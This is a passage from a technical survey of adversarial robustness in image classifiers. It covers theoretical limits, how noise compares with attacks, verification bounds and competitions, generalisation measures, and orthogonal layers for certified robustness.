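| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed depth, ReLU | Narrowest layer larger than a power of the logarithm of the widest |

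Some of the limits on width are probably artifacts of the proofs. Bubeck and colleagues suspect that a more direct argument could remove the upper limit for smooth activations. The last condition in the table is stricter than it looks, because the exponent in the proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and a favourable constant, the layer would need more than $10^{700}$ units. So the theorem describes the limit of very wide networks, and its constants don't apply to real ones.

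Montanari and Wu (2022) treat a wider range of activations in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their proof fixes what a layer's weights do to the given input and treats everything else about those weights as still random.

Some limit on depth is necessary. Each wide random ReLU layer brings the directions of different inputs closer together. Two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° after two. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 90%, a network with at least $d^3$ layers of suitable width gives nearly the same output for every input of a given length. No attack that keeps this length can then flip the sign, but the network is useless as a classifier. For 784 input dimensions, $d^3$ is about 480 million layers. The theorems don't describe how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and $d^3$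 layers.

These results concern the model and hold for any fixed non-zero input. They therefore hold for most inputs from any distribution, including data that another classifier could handle robustly. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) gives the underlying principle that if the gradient has length at least $\beta$ wherever the score is positive, every input with a positive score $f(x)$ lies within $f(x)/\beta$ of the boundary. Conversely, a Lipschitz constant gives a distance below which no perturbation can change the predicted class.

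Some evidence suggests that trained networks behave similarly. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even from odd handwritten digits, after scaling every image to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found a change of at most a few units in length that flipped the network's classification, not far above the predicted scale of 1.

Training may also leave part of the random starting weights in place. Gradient descent changes the weights entering a first-layer unit only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If those inputs lie in a subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it, and an attacker can use these directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that an input change of about the size of the network's output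 can then flip the output's sign. The proof requires, among other things, that a constant fraction of the hidden units is active with the right output sign. If the input has length $\sqrt d$ and the output is about 1, the change is again tiny compared with the input.

### Why random noise seldom causes a flip

Random changes to the coordinates mostly cancel, as in the 100-dimensional example, so random noise of length $\delta$ typically moves an input only $\delta/\sqrt d$ towards the boundary.

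Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a precise bound. If a flat boundary lies at distance $\varepsilon$ and we draw noise evenly from a ball of radius $\delta \ge \varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{flip}] \le \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, noise ten times as long as the smallest attack has at most about a one in ten million chance of changing the classifier's answer. The noise would have to be about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ times as long as the attack to have a good chance of changing it.

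To compare this with real networks, the researchers moved each image along a single gradient direction and recorded the length of the smallest change that flipped its classification. They then tried 2,000 random changes per image at several multiples of that length. The first three rows give medians over two-class tasks, and all figures are for images outside the training set.

| Dataset | Flipped by the attack | Flipped by noise, up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
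|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns include only images that the attack had flipped, and an image counts as a success if any of the random changes flips it. The chance that a single random change succeeds is therefore much lower than these percentages.

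Noise nevertheless worked far more often than the formula predicts. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times as long as the change the attack found, 2,000 attempts should flip at most about 0.02% of the images, but they flipped 40.6%. The real boundaries may curve, and the attack may have missed closer ones because it searched in only one direction. If the true distance were a third of the recorded one, about 3% of the random changes would cross a flat boundary, and at least one of 2,000 attempts would almost always succeed.

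Noise can also change a classifier's output if inputs lie very close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues analyse two classes that fill the two halves of a ball and meet at a flat face. In high dimensions, a typical point is about $1/\sqrt d$ from this face, and noise of fixed length also moves it by about $1/\sqrt d$ in that direction, so the share of flipped inputs doesn't shrink to zero as $d$ grows.

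Adding noise to the training images was a poor defence in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Even large amounts of noise didn't significantly reduce the success of attacks, and accuracy fell sharply.

But an attacker doesn't need full control over the direction. Dohmatob and colleagues show that an attacker who can use only $k$ random directions out of $d$ can still move a linear classifier's score about $\sqrt{k/d}$ times as far as one who can use all $d$. With 100 random directions out of 10,000, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as large to move the score equally far. For standard Gaussian inputs and a boundary through the origin, a perturbation of length 10 is then enough to flip about 68% of the inputs with a positive score, while a typical input has length 100. This helps explain why attacks that only query a model can succeed. One attack they cite succeeded on over 98.6% of ImageNet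 images by changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000.

### The feature-compression account

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, argue that the ratio between the random noise and the attacks a network tolerates can't by itself explain why networks are fragile. In their example, a robust classifier tolerates random noise of order $d$ and attacks of order $\sqrt d$, while a network tolerates noise of order $\sqrt d$ and attacks of constant length. The ratio is $\sqrt d$ for both, yet the network is much easier to attack.

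They blame feature compression, meaning that a network bases its decision on only a small part of the information that separates the classes. Their first theorem uses $d$ random Gaussian points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own class. A classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates any change up to about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 71 for $d = 10{,}000$. They then consider a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class on these points.

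The weights for one class must be perpendicular to all $d - 1$ points of the other classes, which leaves only one possible direction. A point of length $\sqrt d$ typically has a component of size only about 1 in this direction. An attacker can remove that component and move the decision to another class with a change of constant length.

This theorem shows how requiring exact outputs can harm robustness in a special setting. The nearest-point rule is a linear classifier with intercepts, since minimising $\|x - x_i\|_2^2$ is the same as maximising $x_i \cdot x - \tfrac12\|x_i\|_2^2$, so a linear network could be robust on the same data. Robustness also depends on the number of points. With 5,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, many directions are available, and a network with the shortest weights that give the required outputs would tolerate changes of about 50.

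In *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use $2^d$ points of the form $x = Az$, where $A$ is a random Gaussian matrix and $z$ is a vector of $d$ signs, the last of which is the label. Points of different classes are at least of order $\sqrt d$ apart. But a linear network that outputs the label exactly on all of these points has only one possible weight direction, and a change to the input whose length does not grow with $d$ flips its output.

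For nonlinear networks, the theory compares the gradient with the direction from an input to the nearest point of the other class. If the angle between them is large, the scores change slowly along the direct path, and an attacker can get the same change over a shorter distance by following the gradient. This describes the geometry of a fragile network but doesn't explain why training produces such an angle.

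The predicted compression was close to the measured value in nine of ten trained networks with 12 inputs. In the other network, the prediction was 0.07 and the measured value 0.78, because the network had not learned the expected direction. Predicted and measured averages also matched well for 7 to 17 inputs. Dimensions this small are a better test of the proposed mechanism than of growth with $\sqrt d$. Nonlinear networks for MNIST and ImageNet reportedly show similar compression.

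### Limits that hold for any classifier

Other results place the cause in the data. They rely on concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional distributions, any region that contains a reasonable share of the inputs is close to almost all the others. For standard Gaussian inputs, if a region contains a share $p$, then the share of inputs within a 2-norm distance $t$ of it is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + t\big).$$

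Suppose a classifier of any design assigns half of these inputs to each class. Taking $p = 0.5$ and $t = 2.33$ shows that at least 99% of inputs either belong to class B or lie within 2.33 of an input that does, and the same is true for class A. With 10,000 coordinates, this distance is 2.3% of a typical input's length. A flat boundary through the origin achieves this limit exactly, so a more complicated network that also splits the inputs equally cannot be more robust.

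A change of answer isn't always an error, since the true class may change at the same place. To limit the distance to an error, we can apply the same argument to the region where the classifier is wrong. If that region contains 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. This limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, as in the earlier example with random bits.

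The distance $t$ doesn't depend on $d$, but typical inputs have length $\sqrt d$, so the same distance becomes a smaller percentage of the input's length as $d$ grows. This requires the coordinates to vary independently. Suppose we copy each of 10,000 Gaussian coordinates 64 times. The input now has 640,000 coordinates, but its length and the distance between any two inputs both grow by a factor of 8. A classifier that averages the copies is as robust as before relative to the input's length, so the limit stays at 2.3%. With 640,000 independent coordinates, the limit would be 0.29%.

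Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and more so at higher resolution. The number of pixels can therefore greatly overstate both the number of ways in which real images vary and the vulnerability that no classifier could avoid. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues raise this objection to earlier limits by Gilmer and colleagues, who used points on concentric spheres, and by Shafahi and colleagues, who assumed a bounded density over the whole input space.

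## How close do the bounds come to measured attack success?

For a linear classifier with two classes, the upper bound exactly equals the damage from the strongest attack. For a neural network, an attack gives a lower bound on adversarial risk and a proof gives an upper bound. If both describe the same problem, the true risk lies between them, and the upper bound exceeds it by at most the difference between the two.

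### Comparing like with like

The attack and the bound have to be compared in the same norm. The product bound limits the effect of a change with a given 2-norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows changes with a 2-norm of up to $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, and the bound should be computed with 1.74. Using 8/255 (about 0.03) instead would make the bound about 55 times too small, and the attack could easily exceed it.

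The budgets also have to match exactly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule change in an annual contest for programs that try to prove properties of networks. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so one program could prove a network safe while another produced an accepted counterexample. Since 2026, counterexamples have to lie within the limits, with no tolerance.

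Using the same test images for both measurements removes another source of error. With error rates near 50%, two separate samples of 200 images can differ by about ten percentage points by chance. Chance has a larger effect in very small samples. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the verifier failed on all ten images, but this would happen about 6% of the time even if it could prove a quarter of all test images safe.

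Finally, attack success rate leaves out the inputs that a network gets wrong without an attack, while adversarial risk includes them. Let $a$ be the accuracy without an attack, $r$ the accuracy under a particular attack and $c$ the certified accuracy. The success rate of the strongest possible attack then satisfies

$$\frac{a - r}{a} \;\le\; \text{highest success rate} \;\le\; \frac{a - c}{a}.$$

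### What the standard attacks measure

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at the input or at a random point within the budget. It repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each input value and takes a small step that increases the loss. If a step goes outside the budget, PGD moves back to the nearest point within it. The measured error is the share of inputs for which the search ends at a point the classifier gets wrong.

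Measured attack success depends on how extensively the attack searches. Many studies use ten or twenty steps from one starting point. One VNN-COMP benchmark excludes images whose classification PGD could change using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail, so its result depends less on the weaknesses of any single attack.

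A weak attack makes an upper bound look looser than it is. For example, the original test of one image defence measured an adversarial risk of 25%, but Uesato and colleagues then broke the defence completely. An upper bound of 100% was therefore exact, although the original test would have made it seem 75 percentage points too high.

Attacks can fail because the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction, which researchers call gradient masking. They can also miss rare counterexamples. SoundnessBench, a VNN-COMP benchmark, deliberately includes counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD, to test whether a verifier wrongly declares a network that has them safe.

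### CLEVER, an estimate that passed for a bound

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a score called CLEVER, which was meant to measure robustness without depending on any attack. It estimates how large a change an input can withstand, in these steps:

1. Draw random points from a ball around the input.
2. At each point, measure the steepness of the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's.
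3. Use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the greatest steepness anywhere in the ball.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate.

If step 3 gave the true maximum, the result would be a valid certificate within the ball. But sampling can miss a steep region, which makes the estimated safe distance too long. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library, calls the score an estimate. It also states that no change smaller than the score can produce the rival class, which only a true bound would justify.

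Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a counterexample in which any easily attacked network is modified to first round each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The rounding hardly changes the network's answers or its vulnerability. But it makes the function flat almost everywhere, so random sampling finds a steepness of zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

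CLEVER's theory requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. Suppose the function has one input and the ramps take up a ten-thousandth of each step. A thousand random points then miss every ramp about 90% of the time, although the function is 10,000 times steeper on the ramps than on average. Rounding errors can have a similar effect, for example when a sigmoid's gradient is so small that the computer stores it as zero.

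A weak attack makes a valid bound look too pessimistic, but the bound still holds. CLEVER erred in the optimistic direction, since its supposed upper limit on attackability can fall below the true value without any warning to the user.

A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), replaces a non-differentiable step such as rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This deals with the rounding example, but the user has to know which part of the network hides the gradient. In the original experiments, CLEVER scores agreed well with the size of the changes that attacks needed. The score may therefore help to compare ordinary networks, but it can't certify that a network is robust.

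### Gaps on the same networks

The product bound is nearly useless for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind. In the ordinary image classifier of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the attack needed a median change about 80 times as large as the median change the bound certified as harmless. The bounds for unseen inputs are even looser. Those computed for VGG networks exceeded $10^9$, while the measured error can't exceed 1.

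Adversarial training lowers the error under attack without necessarily making a proof feasible, as the adversarially trained network of Melis and colleagues showed.

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a PGD attack, several verifiers and the product bound on the same 200 images per dataset. They first retrained every network to have a small product bound, because the comparison would otherwise have been uninformative. The product bound therefore looks much better in the figures below than it would for ordinary or adversarially trained networks. All budgets are in the 2-norm, and the errors are 100% minus the reported accuracies.

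| Dataset and network | Budget | Error found by PGD (lower bound) | Best proof (upper bound) | Product bound (upper bound) | β-CROWN (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 46% | 47% | 71% | 64% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 15.5% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 84% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 16% | 20.5% | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 44.5% | 51% | 61% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 67% | 97% |
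| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 49.5% | 54% | 60.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 52.5% | 95% |

In the first row, the best proof comes from a semidefinite program that took about 0.3 hours per image. It shows that PGD missed at most one image in a hundred, so nearly all of the 25-point gap between the attack and the product bound is due to looseness in the bound. In the other rows, the best proof is SDP-CROWN, and the true error under attack could be anywhere between the values in the first two error columns. For CNN-B, the product bound is between 16.5 and 26.5 points too high.

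For the fully connected MNIST network, using LipSDP to get a tighter global Lipschitz constant lowered the upper bound only from 71% to 69.5%. This suggests that most of the remaining looseness comes from applying one constant to every input. In the ordinary network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, by contrast, most of the looseness came from multiplying the layer norms.

β-CROWN is a more elaborate method that did worse than the product bound in every row except the first. It encloses each unit's output between two straight lines and carries these limits through the network. If the result is too loose, it splits the problem into cases in which a particular ReLU unit is active or inactive. This works well for maximum-norm attacks, but for a 2-norm attack the method finds its lines for the whole cube around the ball of allowed inputs.

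For example, suppose an attacker wants to minimise $-\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ over the disc of radius 1 around zero. Since $\mathrm{relu}(x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12|x|$, a lower bound requires a limit on $|x_1| + |x_2|$. This sum can reach 2 in the square that encloses the disc, but only $\sqrt2$ in the disc itself. The limit for the square gives a lower bound of $-1.71$, while the limit for the disc gives $-1.41$, which is exact. SDP-CROWN uses the limit for the ball when computing its linear bounds. With $n$ coordinates, this can shrink their constant terms by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

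### Exact verification in 2026

Methods that split a problem into cases can in principle always finish with either a proof or a counterexample. VNN-COMP measures how often they do so within a time limit. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 13 programs and 30 benchmarks. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

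The benchmark designers chose networks and problems to suit the contest, and many of the networks are small, so verifiers can't necessarily settle 94% of questions about ordinary image classifiers. Two image transformers for CIFAR-10, trained mainly with PGD attacks, have about 70,000 parameters each. One benchmark uses a VGG-16 network with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel.

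Proofs are still harder to find than attacks. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs PGD and then a quick bound calculation, found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple entered fewer benchmarks, which explains some of the difference, but it came much closer to the winner on counterexamples than on proofs.

One new benchmark draws its problems from networks trained to be easy to certify. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives two values from the earlier formula, the first counting undecided images as safe and the second counting them as flippable.

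| CIFAR-10 network | Maximum-norm budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 13.1–20.9% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 12.6–29.4% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.6–37.9% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 37.8–40.1% |

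At a budget of 8/255, the proven bounds are within about two percentage points of the true success rate. At 2/255, the wider network has lower certified accuracy, but we can't tell which network is harder to attack because the ranges overlap.

Models built only to withstand attacks, such as those collected in the public benchmark RobustBench, reach much higher measured accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about twice the certified accuracy of CNN-7. CNN-7's accuracy under the strongest attack is at most 36.83%, so the difference arises because CNN-7 is easier to attack, not because its proofs are loose.

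Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, although this count includes cases where it claimed a counterexample but didn't supply one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no incorrect results listed.

### Can a useless number still rank models?

A bound of $10^9$ guarantees nothing, but such bounds could still help someone choose between models if they were lower for the ones that generalise better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this idea for ordinary generalisation in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, varying the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser.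 They trained each network until its loss reached the same threshold, then computed 40 complexity measures.

They compared rankings with Kendall's coefficient $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

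Such a correlation can be misleading. In these experiments, a measure that captured only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure scored 0.11 in this comparison.

Many norm-based measures did badly. The bound based on the product of spectral norms had a very strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so it tended to be higher for networks with smaller gaps. Measures of how much noise the weights can tolerate, including some from PAC-Bayes theory, did best overall.

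Later studies partly confirmed this. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments, looking for measures that work in every setting, not just on average. Most reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth. Norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did.

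*In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) again found that Frobenius and spectral norms predicted generalisation poorly, while effective rank was among the best predictors. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) extended the ranking test to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which are harder to classify than clean ones but aren't adversarial.

### Ranking models under attack

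Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, ran a similar test for the robust generalisation gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, using three architectures and four training methods, including ordinary training. They also varied the number of attack steps in training, the optimiser, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They measured robustness with ten-step PGD, partly because AutoAttack would have taken too much computation.

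The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every training image correctly under attack, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images. The table gives Kendall's coefficient between each measure and the gap. The last column compares only networks with similar average losses on attacked training images.

| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar loss under attack |
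|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | $-0.13$ | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 0.18 | 0.32 | $-0.11$ |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Length of the loss gradient at the input | $-0.42$ | $-0.42$ | $-0.35$ |
| Probability margin on attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

The path norm is the network's total output for an input of all ones after squaring every weight.

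The product of spectral norms was almost no help in ranking the networks. The product of Frobenius norms did better among networks with the same architecture, where its correlation coefficient of 0.37 means that about 68% of pairs were in the right order. It can't be used to compare architectures, because its logarithm ranged from about 50 to 100 in one architecture and from 140 to 200 in another. Across more than 100 models from RobustBench, the correlation within an architecture was weaker and varied widely, averaging 0.12 for CIFAR-10 and 0.30 for CIFAR-100.

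Kim and colleagues also repeated the comparison that changes one setting at a time, and stressed that the results varied widely around their averages. Some of this variation is unavoidable. For example, the number of attack steps had only two values, so each comparison had to give either 1 or $-1$.

Large margins on attacked training images are the strongest predictor in the table because they come with low training error under attack, which leaves more room for a gap. Among networks with similar losses on those images, the coefficient falls from 0.79 to 0.13. A network that fails on every attacked image, as the ordinary VGG-19 network did, has no gap. The same effect may also help explain why networks with steeper loss gradients tended to have smaller gaps, although that correlation weakened only slightly among networks with similar losses.

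A measure that predicts the gap therefore doesn't necessarily identify the network that is hardest to attack. The path norm's correlation with accuracy under attack on test images was only 0.02. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) interprets the results as implying that increasing the margin beyond some point may harm robust generalisation. Kim and colleagues did get their best test results from networks with a moderate loss on attacked training images, but a correlation with the gap alone wouldn't show this.

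### The critique of uniform convergence

The generalisation bounds in earlier sections limit the generalisation gap for every classifier in a class at once, a technique called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that for ordinary generalisation this technique can fail no matter how the class is chosen.

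The first experiment used five-layer networks trained on different numbers of MNIST images, with one image per training step. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. But the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the two bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8.

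The bounds behaved better with larger batches. That may be why *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* found that most measures correctly predict the effect of more data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) tested a simpler explanation, that a network's margins are distorted only around its training examples, but found no strong evidence for it.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence fails for a linear classifier. A few input coordinates identify the class perfectly, and a very large number contain only Gaussian noise. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$, and uses the total as the weights. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the margins are approximately:

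| Input | From the useful coordinates | From the noise coordinates | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | $0 \pm 1$ | $4 \pm 1$ |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | $-32$ | $-28$ |

The classifier gets about 99.996% of new inputs right, yet it misclassifies every training example when that example's noise is reversed. Reversed noise has the same distribution as the original noise, so the reversed examples are a typical sample. Uniform convergence requires the error on a typical sample to be close to the true error for every classifier that training might produce. Here the two differ by almost 100 percentage points, so the resulting bound is vacuous even though the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

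A two-layer ReLU network showed the same behaviour in an experiment where the two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The trained network did well on new points, but when the researchers moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument applies only to bounds that limit the difference between sample error and true error in both directions. A purely one-sided bound could avoid the problem, but they know of no easy way to derive one, and they show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds don't avoid it. They also acknowledge that two-sided bounds could still work when training includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay. Setting the noise weights in the linear example to zero gives a simpler classifier with a good bound, but that bound doesn't apply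 to the original classifier.

Yi and colleagues refine norm-based bounds further by also accounting for the network's architecture, which may make the bounds smaller. They still bound the gap using weight norms and the network's sensitivity to noise in its weights.

In the linear example, a bound near 100% is far too high for the classifier's ordinary risk but accurate for its adversarial risk. The weight vector has a length of about 190, so a new input with a margin of 4 lies only 0.02 from the decision boundary, which is small compared with a typical input's length of 5.7. Training examples lie about 0.19 from the boundary. An attacker with a 2-norm budget of 0.1 can therefore flip the classification of practically every new input but no training example, so the robust generalisation gap is close to 100%.

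## Does training a network to have a small bound make it harder to attack?

One way to test whether a large bound makes a network easy to attack is to change the bound during training and then attack the trained network. This is more direct than comparing existing networks, which can't show that the bound is the cause because networks with different bounds usually differ in other ways too.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) was an early attempt. For each square weight matrix $W$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, it adds this penalty to the training loss:

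$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2 = \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i(\sigma_i^2 - 1)^2.$$

The penalty is zero only if every singular value is 1, which makes the matrix orthogonal. Training trades the penalty off against the classification loss, so the layers end up only close to orthogonal. The trained networks matched the best accuracy of the time on ordinary images and did notably better on attacked ones.

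### Smaller norms alone do little

Simpler penalties did less well in later tests. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using either penalties on the layers' norms or clipping of their singular values. These methods reduced the norms and could improve ordinary accuracy, but they had little effect on accuracy under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget of 1/255. Very strong penalties lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

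*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) found that a spectral-norm penalty consistently improved accuracy under PGD attacks on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Across all the datasets and attacks, though, no penalty was clearly best.

Training can lower a norm penalty just by scaling down all of the network's scores. This also shrinks the margins and leaves the decision boundaries where they were, so every attack that worked before still works.

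Layers the penalty doesn't cover can also undo its effect. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) clipped the spectral norms of convolutional layers and found that the batch normalisation layers after them, which rescale each unit's values, compensated with larger norms. Some pairs of convolutional and normalisation layers still had a large combined norm, and clipping the convolutional layer harder made the normalisation layer's norm grow further.

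*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo networks, which include the bound for the whole network in the training loss. If $y$ is the predicted class, $s_j$ are the scores and $P$ is the product bound, the network gets an extra class with the score

$$\max_{j \ne y} s_j + \sqrt2\,P\varepsilon.$$

The predicted class scores higher than this extra class exactly when the margin certificate holds. For example, if the two highest scores are 5 and 3, $P = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the extra class scores 4.41, which is less than 5, so the answer is certified. Halving all the scores also halves $P$, so it doesn't change which class scores highest.

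This training made the bound tighter and several orders of magnitude smaller than in ordinary networks. The steepest slope found near an input was 6–35% of the bound, compared with almost 0% in ordinary networks. A considerable gap can still remain, as it did in the networks that Chiu and colleagues retrained to have a small product bound.

### How an orthogonal layer removes the looseness

Networks can do without the penalty if their layers are orthogonal by construction. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, let training choose any matrix $V$ with independent columns and use it to compute the layer's weights:

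$$W = I - 2Q, \qquad Q = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

$Q$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so $Q^2 = Q$, and $Q$ is also symmetric. Therefore

$$W^\top W = I - 4Q + 4Q^2 = I, \qquad \|W\delta\|_2^2 = \delta^\top W^\top W\delta = \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The layer acts as a mirror and keeps the length of every input change. For example, the column $V = (1, 2)^\top$ gives

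$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.6, -0.8)$, also of length 1. An ordinary gradient step on $V$ always leads to another orthogonal matrix, as long as the columns of $V$ stay independent. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the same formula separately to each spatial frequency.

The product bound is loose for ordinary networks partly because successive layers stretch different directions. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they stretch every direction by a factor of exactly 1. ReLU would still shorten some changes, so many networks with orthogonal layers use MaxMin instead, which sorts the hidden values in pairs. Except at ties, a small enough input change doesn't affect the order, so MaxMin only rearranges the changes in the hidden values and preserves their total length.

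The absolute-value network from earlier had a product bound of 2 with ReLU, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. If it uses MaxMin instead, the first layer can output $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, which sorting turns into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$. A last layer with weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ then returns $|x|$. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound equals the Lipschitz constant.

An exact Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee an exact certificate. The score $1 + |x|$ has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero. At $x = 1$ the score is 2, so the certificate covers changes up to 2, but no change of any size can make the score negative. The activation folds the input space, so an attacker who follows the slope downhill reaches a fold, beyond which the score rises again. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that if a two-class score is smooth with a slope of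 exactly 1 near the boundary, it equals the distance to the boundary in that region.

### How far the gap closes

Lai and colleagues built an image classifier called BRONet from these layers. The norm of its first layer is only penalised, while the norms of later layers are limited to 1. They tested the same networks with the certificate and with AutoAttack, using equal 2-norm budgets. Each range in the table runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under AutoAttack, and accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between the two.

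| Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.1% | 54.3% | 41.0% |
| 36/255 | 69.9–76.1% | 40.0–47.3% | 29.2–36.3% |
| 72/255 | 55.3–69.7% | 28.7–41.0% | 19.7–31.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4–62.6% | 19.4–35.5% | 12.3–27.5% |

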